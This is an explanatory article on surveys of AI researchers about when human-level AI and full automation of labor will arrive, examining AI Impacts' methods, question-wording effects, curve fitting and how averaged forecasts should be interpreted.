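# What surveys of AI researchers can show about when human-level AI will arrive, and how their dates are used

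## How AI researchers are asked for a date, and what they have answered

In surveys about human-level AI, people who publish AI research estimate when machines will outperform humans at every task or every job. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. In the headline result from October 2023, the respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

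*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, lists similar expert surveys by other teams going back to 2009. Dates from different teams are hard to compare because the questions differ. Even a 2019 follow-up to the first ESPAI, by Zhang and colleagues, reworded or altered many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts has kept its own wording almost unchanged since 2016, so readers can compare dates across its rounds.

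### Who answers

AI Impacts writes to everyone who recently published at selected venues and whose email address it can find. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. One accepted paper is enough, whatever the researcher's reputation, so a doctoral student counts as much as a professor who runs a laboratory.

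For the 2023 round, AI Impacts found 20,066 email addresses, covering 92% of the authors on its list, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It first tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003 people and offered payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Emails to 1,607 people bounced or failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 (15%) answered at least one question.

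The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the vagueness is deliberate. The survey also covers the risks of AI, and she did not want people's views on those risks to affect whether they took part. The payment, advance announcement and many reminders were also meant to bring in people who would otherwise not bother to respond.

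With a 15% response rate, most of the researchers contacted did not answer. Grace argues that this rate is ordinary for so large a mailing. She cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited in a similar way, got 4%. These comparisons are reassuring about how AI Impacts ran the survey, but they are not evidence that the people who didn't respond think like those who did.

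Participation rates by group help show whether nonresponse skewed the dates. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, women about 66% as likely, and people who took their first degree in Asia 84% as likely. The respondents with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machines sooner than the others did, so fuller participation from that group would probably have made the date somewhat earlier. This comparison would not detect differences of opinion unrelated to citations, sex or place of study.

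Most people who start the survey finish it. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often, which 90% answered, was about how many years until machines could take over the occupation of AI researcher.

### What a respondent sees

The survey takes about 15 minutes. AI Impacts has more questions than one person would be willing to answer, so it shows most of them to a random fraction of the respondents. The question about human-level machines has two versions, one about tasks and one about occupations, given to different people. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the version about tasks and 774 answered the version about occupations.

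The task version is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Another instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption", matters a good deal because it makes the date an estimate of when machines could do the work, not of when they will be widely used for it.

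An HLMI date is a prediction of what machines will be able to do, not of mass unemployment or any other particular change in the economy. If machines could operate on patients better than any surgeon and for less money, they would count as having mastered surgery, even if the law required every hospital to keep employing surgeons. To meet the definition, machines must do every task, including house wiring as well as programming, better than people and for less money. Machines that equal people at most tasks do not qualify, and neither do machines that beat people at everything but cost ten times as much.

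The occupation version is about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility apply here too. Respondents first estimate when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also think of an existing job that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate a date for it. People who receive the HLMI version do not answer these questions first.

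Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until HLMI or FAOL becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely. One person might answer 8, 25 and 70 years. In the fixed-years format, they give a probability for each of three horizons, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years. Another person might answer 10%, 35% and 60%. Respondents are assigned a format at random and keep it throughout the survey to avoid confusion. In principle, both formats should elicit the same beliefs.

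AI Impacts also uses these formats for narrower milestones. The 2023 round had 39 of them, including folding laundry and building a payment-processing website, and each respondent gave dates for four. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any would choose to. AI Impacts tested its questions beforehand on people who took the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant.

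### The dates

AI Impacts turns the pairs into a date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues give these years for the first three rounds.

| Round | Fieldwork | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
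| 2023 | October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next fifteen months or so. The FAOL date has moved more, first 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. In every round it falls more than sixty years after the HLMI date, although machines that can do every task would seem able to do every job.

The wider invitation list AI Impacts used in 2023 does not seem to explain that survey's earlier dates. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues held opinions similar to those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors. They also tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among people who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The change was statistically significant for both HLMI (p = .0001) and FAOL (p = .0052), so chance differences in who responded are unlikely to explain it.

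The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but they also gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two years earlier than the 10% date in the 2022 round. They gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving by 2037. The 2027 date attracts less attention than 2047, but it is arguably more important for anyone whose job is to prepare for an early arrival.

In December 2024, AI Impacts ran the fourth round, again surveying researchers who had published at top venues and asking nearly the same questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 who had responded a year earlier. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out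 soon", but AI Impacts did not post the report until September 2026. A search did not find the report's dates for HLMI and FAOL, so the 2023 dates are the latest available here.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey of AI researchers newer than the 2024 round. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

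### When the answers were collected

Survey respondents can only draw on what has happened by the time they answer. The 2022 round closed in August, three months before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the 2023 round opened almost a year after that release. The HLMI date fell by thirteen years between the two rounds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that in December 2024 the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By late November, Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, listed the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, among the problems that mathematicians had resolved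 that year with substantial help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The respondents of 2023 and 2024 knew none of this when they answered. Anyone who quotes 2047 in December 2026 as what AI researchers think is quoting what they thought three years ago. The mistake is easy to make because the journal paper with the 2023 results is dated October 2025.

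### A forecast or an opinion

Suppose that the fieldwork date is always attached. There remain two quite different things that 2047 could be evidence of.

A researcher's answer could be a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. The survey's usefulness then depends on whether events that researchers give a 50% chance happen about half the time, and whether their errors cancel out or all lean in one direction. If the errors lean in one direction, surveying more researchers will not help.

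The date a survey reports could also be a measurement of what people in the field believe. A larger and more representative sample does help with this, and the measurement can be good even if human-level AI arrives in 2030 or never. It would be unreliable if the sample were unlike the field, or if respondents had no view until the questionnaire required one.

The literature treats the surveys both as forecasts and as records of what researchers believe, sometimes within a few lines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists them among the methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI, a label with no agreed definition), but describes their strength as being that they "capture the beliefs of domain experts". Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", and that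 the predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth, but they still consider them "one important piece of the puzzle".

In the *FAQ* Grace goes further and calls the guesses "probably not a reliable forecast". She gives two reasons for listening to them. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, and the answers refute this. This reason holds even if every date in the table is wrong, as long as the survey measured opinion accurately. The second is that policy always depends on somebody's guess about the future, and where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. This reason holds only if the answers are at least slightly better forecasts than the alternatives.

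If the survey forecasts when HLMI will arrive, the drop from 2060 to 2047 is a reason to believe that HLMI is closer than it looked in 2022. If the survey measures researchers' opinions, the drop shows that they changed their minds around the time ChatGPT was released, whether or not they had good reason to.

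## What question wording does to the date

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked about human-level machines in two wordings and two answer formats, and both choices changed the date greatly. Researchers asked about tasks (HLMI) gave a 50% chance within 24 years, while those asked about occupations (FAOL) gave a 50% chance within 93 years. Among those asked about HLMI, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for numbers of years reached 50% at 17 years, while those who were given numbers of years and asked for probabilities reached it at 34. AI Impacts assigned wordings and formats at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions beforehand, and the differences must come from the questions.

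### Every task but not every job

A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably take over every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it might well arrive earlier, because some tasks are not part of anybody's job. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the web page for the first round, states that HLMI is "logically required to be after full automation of labor".

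The respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. Taken as one set of beliefs, their answers imply that machines will outdo people at everything from 2047, but that nobody will be able to build a machine to take over at least one occupation until 2116. Laws and customers' preferences cannot explain the gap, because both questions are about feasibility.

The same thing happens with single occupations. In 2023 the dates for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the date for HLMI, although surgery and AI research are surely among the tasks HLMI covers. Solving a long-standing mathematical problem also got a later date than HLMI, 27 years away compared with 24, but this is a weaker example because human mathematicians had not solved those problems either.

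The curves that AI Impacts fits to people's answers don't cause any of this. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers from the 2023 data as respondents typed them.

| Median answer, October 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
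| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

At the 50% point, the FAOL answer is 3.5 times the HLMI answer, close to the ratio of 3.9 between the published dates. But the exact figure of 93 years depends on the curves. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, and their median probability of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, so any 50% date for them is an extrapolation.

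### Why the wordings might differ

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Their January 2024 preprint lists more possible explanations than the journal version does. A former AI Impacts employee goes through most of these explanations in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and finds none completely satisfactory.

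One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI group is told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Without that instruction, researchers who expect a catastrophe to hold back their field would give a later date. But to explain the gap, the catastrophe would have to delay AI research by most of a century. The essay points out that COVID did not delay AI by decades, and says most respondents probably don't read the questions closely enough for the instruction to matter. AI Impacts could easily test this by giving the instruction to a random half of the FAOL group.

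The order of the questions is a better explanation for the gap. Just before the FAOL question, people in the FAOL group think of a job they expect to be among the last automated and estimate a date for it. In 2016 the median respondent gave that job a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being automatable in 50, 100 and 200 years. For FAOL the figures were 50, 90 and 200, so many people seem to have carried the date over. The survey doesn't ask the HLMI group to think of the hardest task, so if question order is the cause of the gap, the FAOL date is arguably the more considered of the two. A fair test would put the FAOL question to one group without asking about occupations first, and the HLMI question to another group after they had named the hardest task they could think of.

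Question order cannot fully explain this, however. AI researcher is one of the four occupations that respondents date before they name a last job, and in 2023 it already had a later date than any of the 39 narrow tasks. One of those tasks was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run the study and write a publishable paper, which respondents put 19 years away. Much the same work seems to get an earlier date when AI Impacts describes it as a task than as a job.

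The remaining possibility is that respondents take the questions about tasks and occupations to describe different events. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last count against this, because one would expect more manual jobs, such as plumbing, if physical work were the obstacle they had in mind. In 2023 the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49.

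The preprint also suggests that people may read FAOL as the date when machines will actually have replaced workers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, raises a similar idea, that respondents expect humans to bar machines from at least one job. "Full automation of labor" does sound like a change in the economy, but anyone who read it that way missed a repeated instruction. Two questions before FAOL, AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* asks people to name one of the last jobs to become automatable and reminds them to "consider feasibility, not adoption".

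The LessWrong author's best guess is that the discrepancy comes from what people imagine a "task" to be. Someone who pictures tasks as narrow and well specified could believe that machines will be able to do all of them by 2047 but still be unable to hold down a job, with its vague expectations and open-ended responsibilities. This fits the later date for the occupation of AI researcher better than the other explanations do. A reader commenting on *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests that respondents give a later date for full automation because it includes automating every managerial and political decision, which they do not want to contemplate.

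Asking the same people both questions, as the essay proposes, would help a good deal. If researchers who have both definitions in front of them still put FAOL decades later, they see two events and can explain what happens in between. If their dates converge, the gap comes from the way AI Impacts presents each question to people who see only one. (Some would no doubt adjust their answers just to look consistent, so the result would need careful reading.)

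Existing data could also help show whether the examples people see shape what they take "every task" to mean. According to the essay, people in the HLMI group dated four of the narrow tasks before they dated HLMI. If the examples do have this effect, those who happened to get easy tasks should have given earlier HLMI dates. Respondents' own words may also provide direct evidence. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) followed the FAOL question with two optional ones, about how people had interpreted it and which considerations had mattered to their answers.

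Without such tests, choosing a date is a matter of judgement, and people who have studied the survey choose differently. thezvi thinks researchers were probably thinking far more clearly about tasks, and would mostly disregard 2116. The LessWrong author is unsure whether the median researcher expects human-level AI in the foreseeable future or perhaps never. Adamczewski pools the two groups with equal weight, which gives a median of 2073.

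AI Impacts also makes a third, indirect estimate. It asks respondents how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time, then assumes progress continues at the same rate. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the HLMI date and far from the FAOL date. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because many areas could reach human level while some tasks remained out of reach.

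### Years or probabilities

The answer format has a smaller effect than the gap between tasks and occupations, but it is cleaner evidence that wording matters. Both format groups read the same definition of HLMI and the same instructions, so the difference can't be explained by their having different events in mind. A person who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer 50% when asked about 20 years. In 2023 the median respondent who gave years chose 20 for the 50% chance, but the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30% and reached 50% only at 40 years.

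In every round, people have given later dates when the question named the years than when it named the probabilities. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the median answer was 40. When it asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the format affected answers to all its prediction questions and in its pilot studies. Early tests on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, also produced later dates when the questions named the years.

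Question wording also shifts the dates for jobs much more ordinary than "every task". In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers about retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, that answer would have been later than about 85% of the others.

AI Impacts does not know which format gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the results from the two formats, and later rounds used the same method. The published figure of 24 years is almost exactly the geometric mean of the two groups' figures, 17 and 34 years (√(17 × 34) ≈ 24).

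Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. If seemingly unimportant changes in a question produce large changes in the answers, they write, even the aggregate answer is not an accurate guide. They cite a more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which members of the public estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers have more relevant knowledge and are more used to numbers, which may protect them from swings that large, but it has not protected them from a factor of two. (Whether answers this unstable reflect any settled opinion at all is a further question.)

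### What more respondents cannot fix

A survey average can be wrong in two ways. Sampling error comes from the luck of who happened to answer, and it shrinks as the number of respondents grows. Shared error pushes everyone's answers the same way, and it stays the same size whether 20 people answer or 20,000. If a wording makes researchers overlook the hardest tasks, inviting another thousand researchers will only produce another thousand answers that overlook them. The errors combine like this:

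(total error)² = (shared error)² + (spread between individuals)² ÷ (number of respondents)

The HLMI and FAOL dates are easiest to compare in natural logarithms of years, because people's answers differ by multiples. Doubling the number of years adds about 0.69 on this scale, whether from 10 to 20 or from 50 to 100. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is ln(93/24), or about 1.35. Their midpoint on this scale is about 47 years, and each is about 0.68 from it, or roughly a factor of two.

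In Adamczewski's figures for the HLMI group, 15% of the people who gave a date for a 50% chance chose 7 years or less, the median was 20 years, and 15% chose 50 years or more. If the logarithms of these answers follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1. With 1,714 answers, the sampling error is then 1 divided by the square root of 1,714, or 0.024, which is about seven months for a date 24 years away.

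If 0.68 is the right size for the shared error, it is 28 times the sampling error of 0.024. Quadrupling the number of respondents would halve the sampling error but barely change the total error. The average of 1,714 answers would be about as accurate as the average of two answers with the same individual spread and no shared error.

As Adamczewski explains, the confidence bands on AI Impacts' charts measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of respondents. That is a smaller problem than the effect of question wording, which the bands don't cover. The band for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that this is because the sample was larger, not because predictions converged. The narrow band does not show the range of plausible dates for HLMI.

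The figure of 0.68 is rough, because two wordings are a very small sample of all the ways to ask. If people who answer about FAOL have a different event in mind, 0.68 overstates the effect of wording on the HLMI date. The difference between the formats would then be a better guide, and half of that difference is about 0.35, still 14 times the sampling error. The true shared error could also be larger than 0.68, because researchers might misjudge the speed of progress however they are asked, and comparing wordings can't detect that error.

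### How far a reader should move

These numbers matter to anyone who uses the survey to revise their own estimate. A reader in late 2023 might have thought HLMI as likely as not within 10 years, with a spread of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, which means about a two-in-three chance that it arrives between 5 and 20 years away. The reader then learns that the survey's figure is 24 years. The usual way to combine the two estimates is to average their logarithms, weighting each by one over the square of its uncertainty.

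If the reader considers the survey as uncertain as their own view, with an error of 0.7 (about the size of the shared error above), the two estimates get equal weight. The new median is the square root of 10 × 24, or about 15.5 years, and the spread falls from 0.7 to about 0.5. The reader's median date moves substantially, from 2033 to about late 2038.

Now suppose the reader counts only the sampling error of 0.024. The survey then gets 99.9% of the weight and the reader's earlier opinion almost none, so the new median is 23.97 years. The new spread is also 0.024, so the reader should now be two-thirds sure that HLMI will arrive within about seven months of a particular date in 2047. Nobody should be that confident, and the respondents were not, since in the same survey they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. The mistake is to treat the uncertainty in the average answer as if it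 were the uncertainty in when HLMI will arrive.

The result depends on the choice of date as well as on the error.

| Survey figure used | Error assigned to it | Reader's new median |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years (HLMI) | 0.024 | 24 years |
| 24 years (HLMI) | 0.35 | 20 years |
| 24 years (HLMI) | 0.7 | 15.5 years |
| 47 years (midpoint) | 0.7 | 22 years |
| 93 years (FAOL) | 0.7 | 30.5 years |

With the same error of 0.7, a reader who happens to see the FAOL date gets a figure nearly twice that of a reader who sees the HLMI date. This is a problem if the two questions are about the same thing.

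The calculation assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, which excludes the possibility that HLMI never arrives. It also assumes that the survey's date is as likely to be too early as too late. A reader who has reason to think that researchers usually give dates that are too late should correct the 24 years before averaging. Finally, it assumes that the reader's view and the survey are independent, which they seldom are. Someone who formed an opinion partly from the 2022 survey, or from the same news about ChatGPT that the respondents had seen, shares some of their errors and should change their estimate less than the table suggests.

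The reader's confidence matters just as much. If the same reader's spread were 1.4 instead of 0.7, their estimate would move from 10 years to about 20, even with a survey error of 0.7. The survey is most useful to people who have not thought much about the subject.

### Whether the survey can still measure change

Even if a question's wording shifts the date, repeated surveys can still show whether forecasts have changed. AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly constant, and if that wording adds the same error each time, the error disappears when one round is subtracted from another. In the same way, a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy still shows whether somebody has lost weight. Even thezvi, who finds the contrast between 2047 and 2116 senseless, would keep the 2116 date to compare with answers to similar wordings in other years.

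The fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is the best evidence for this use. Grace and colleagues tested its significance using only the fixed-probabilities format, which makes the comparison simple because respondents in both rounds gave a number of years for the same 50% chance. After leaving out the most extreme answers, they found an average drop of 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. For FAOL the drop was 37.5 years, with a much wider interval, from 13.1 to 62.0.

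Since the previous round, the expected wait fell by a little over a third under both wordings, from about 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL. The two groups gave waits that differed by a factor of about four, but the proportional falls were so similar that they are unlikely to be noise.

Between 2016 and 2022, however, the wait for HLMI shortened from 45 years to about 38, while the wait for FAOL lengthened from about 120 to 142. The FAOL samples were small, with 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and chance alone could explain the lengthening. Still, the first two rounds on their own would have suggested that the direction of change depended on the wording.

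The reply also depends on respondents reading the words the same way each time, which identical wording cannot guarantee. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a researcher who read "every task" may have thought of robots and driving as readily as of writing and programming. By 2023, the tasks that a chatbot does well may have come to mind first. If so, the HLMI date fell partly because people pictured easier tasks. This is less likely because the FAOL date fell similarly, and people in that group had to consider a truck driver and a surgeon in both years. AI Impacts could look into it by asking some respondents in each round to list the tasks they had in mind when they chose a date.

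## How far researchers disagree, and what an average of their answers means

AI Impacts got the HLMI date of 2047 by averaging answers that 1,714 people gave in October 2023. Their estimates of when HLMI would be as likely as not to have arrived ranged from a few years away to a century or more. Other reasonable ways of averaging the answers give different dates.

### From three answers to a curve

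A respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability, but AI Impacts needs a probability for every year. It therefore fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, which starts at zero years and can have a long tail, and two numbers fix its shape completely. For each person, AI Impacts looks for the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

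(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Here F(t) is the curve's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that go with the respondent's three times. AI Impacts then takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities at each year and calls the result the aggregate forecast. The headline date is the year when that mean reaches 50%.

For example, suppose three respondents, Ana, Ben and Carla, each think HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does (the simplest kind of gamma distribution). Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within 10 years, Ben within 30 and Carla within 80.

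| | Years to a 20% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Ben | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Carla | 26 | 80 | 186 |
| Average curve | 7 | 26 | 88 |

Ben is the median respondent, and his answer is 30 years. The average curve reaches 50% after about 26 years, a date that none of the three gave. By then Ana's probability is 84%, Ben's is 46% and Carla's is 20%, which average 50%. Carla's answer has more influence on the average at later dates. After 70 years Ana is practically certain and Ben is at 80%, but Carla is still below 50%, so the average doesn't reach 80% until year 88. The average curve is more spread out than Ben's at both ends because it includes both the disagreement between the three people and each person's own uncertainty.

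The same thing happens in the real data. Among people who gave years, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the average curve reached 50% at 17 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the figures were 40 and 34 years. The 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is an average of researchers' probabilities, so it would be wrong to report that half of them expect HLMI by then.

If Carla changes her answer to "never", Ben is still the median respondent, but the average curve's 50% point moves from 26 years to 37. The average can never reach 80%, because a third of the group always gives a probability of zero.

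Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the choice of number made no difference. This is because a wait of 100 million years or a billion gives a probability of roughly zero for any year on the chart. Averaging the years themselves would not work. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, which three answers of "never" among about 380 would be enough to produce. Grace and colleagues also removed 555 answers, from 206 people, in which a milestone became less likely as time went on, which is impossible.

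### Which choices move the date

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different curves and averages. He objects to the gamma distribution because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way. The worst fits missed the respondent's 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% answer.

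Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. He also tried other standard distributions and another measure of fit. None of this changed the aggregate forecast much. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

The choice of average has a large effect. Adamczewski takes the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, so half of their probabilities are above the combined curve and half are below it. He gets his date of 2073 by applying this method to the pooled HLMI and FAOL answers.

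| Analysis of the October 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The last row changes both the pooling and the average, but the 80% column helps separate their effects. If he had pooled the answers and kept the mean, the 80% date would have to fall between 2110 and 2843. Instead it is 2103. The change of curves has little effect, so the switch to the median must have brought the date forward.

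A minority of respondents accounts for the year 2843. Most respondents' curves make FAOL nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable group's curves still give it a much lower probability by then. Their answers lower the mean, as Carla's "never" does, whereas the median doesn't depend on how far below the middle they are.

It isn't obvious which average is better. Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and that he chose it for mathematical convenience, because taking the median of the years or of the probabilities gives the same curve. There is also an argument for using neither the mean nor the median. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person lowers their estimate to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters recommend, would fall from 3.2% to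 1.0%.

That method gives extreme answers a lot of weight, which helps only if the people who give them have good reasons. It also fails on this survey, because a single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero, and many respondents typed 0% or 100%. Adamczewski avoided this by first making the extreme answers less extreme. He found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% had been raised to 10% and every one above 90% lowered to 90%. This is a strange way to treat a survey that asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

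### How wide the range is

The raw answers show the disagreement without any curve fitting. In the table, 15% of respondents gave an answer at or below the figure in the low column, and 15% gave one at or above the figure in the high column.

| Question, October 2023 | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
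| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

In Adamczewski's quartiles for the pooled answers, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers runs from 25% to 100%. These ranges are wide partly because they combine two wordings that produce very different dates, but the table shows that people who answered the same question in the same format also disagreed widely.

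Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities of FAOL for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near one. An average near 50% is a poor description of their views, because few of them gave an answer close to it. HLMI answers are spread more evenly and do not form two clear clusters at any date.

The confidence band on AI Impacts' charts doesn't show this disagreement. Such a band shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the number of people who answered about HLMI rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023. The band should therefore have narrowed by nearly half even if respondents disagreed as much as before, which is why Grace and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign of agreement. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

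Respondents' backgrounds explain little of the spread. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, but that difference is small next to a range from 7 years to 50. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect, though those comparisons used only a few dozen people per group.

An older survey shows the same pattern. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the year when human-level AI, as the survey defined it, would be 50% likely (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). The groups' medians were all between 2040 and 2050, but the standard deviation within each group was between 110 and 200 years. A few very late answers pulled the mean for all respondents to 2081, while the median was 2040.

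Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 people how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

### What averaging can correct

People often defend surveys like this one by saying that individual mistakes cancel out in the average. A simple identity shows how far that is true:

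(error of the average)² = (mean of the individual squared errors) − (variance of the guesses)

The mean squared error of the individual guesses equals the variance of the guesses plus the squared error of the average guess. This is because each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between their guess and the average guess, and the other between the average guess and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over everybody, the cross terms vanish because the differences from the average guess add up to zero.

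Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each make a single guess of when HLMI will arrive, at 10, 30 and 80 years from now, and it arrives after 20. Their errors are 10, 10 and 60 years, so the mean squared error is (100 + 100 + 3,600) ÷ 3, or about 1,267. Their average guess is 40 years, and the variance around it is (900 + 100 + 1,600) ÷ 3, or about 867. The difference between the two results is 400, the square of the average guess's 20-year error.

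The average never does worse than the typical member on this measure, and it does better whenever the members disagree. But it can still do worse than most of them. Ana and Ben were each wrong by 10 years, while the average was wrong by 20 because Carla's guess pulled it a long way.

Averaging does not remove an error that people share. Suppose all three had learned from the same overcautious teacher and added 30 years to their guesses, making them 40, 60 and 110. The variance is still 867, because they disagree as much as before. But the average is now wrong by 50 years, so the identity gives a higher mean squared error of 3,367. All three guesses are too late, so their errors don't cancel, and the average guess is off by as many years as the individual guesses are on average.

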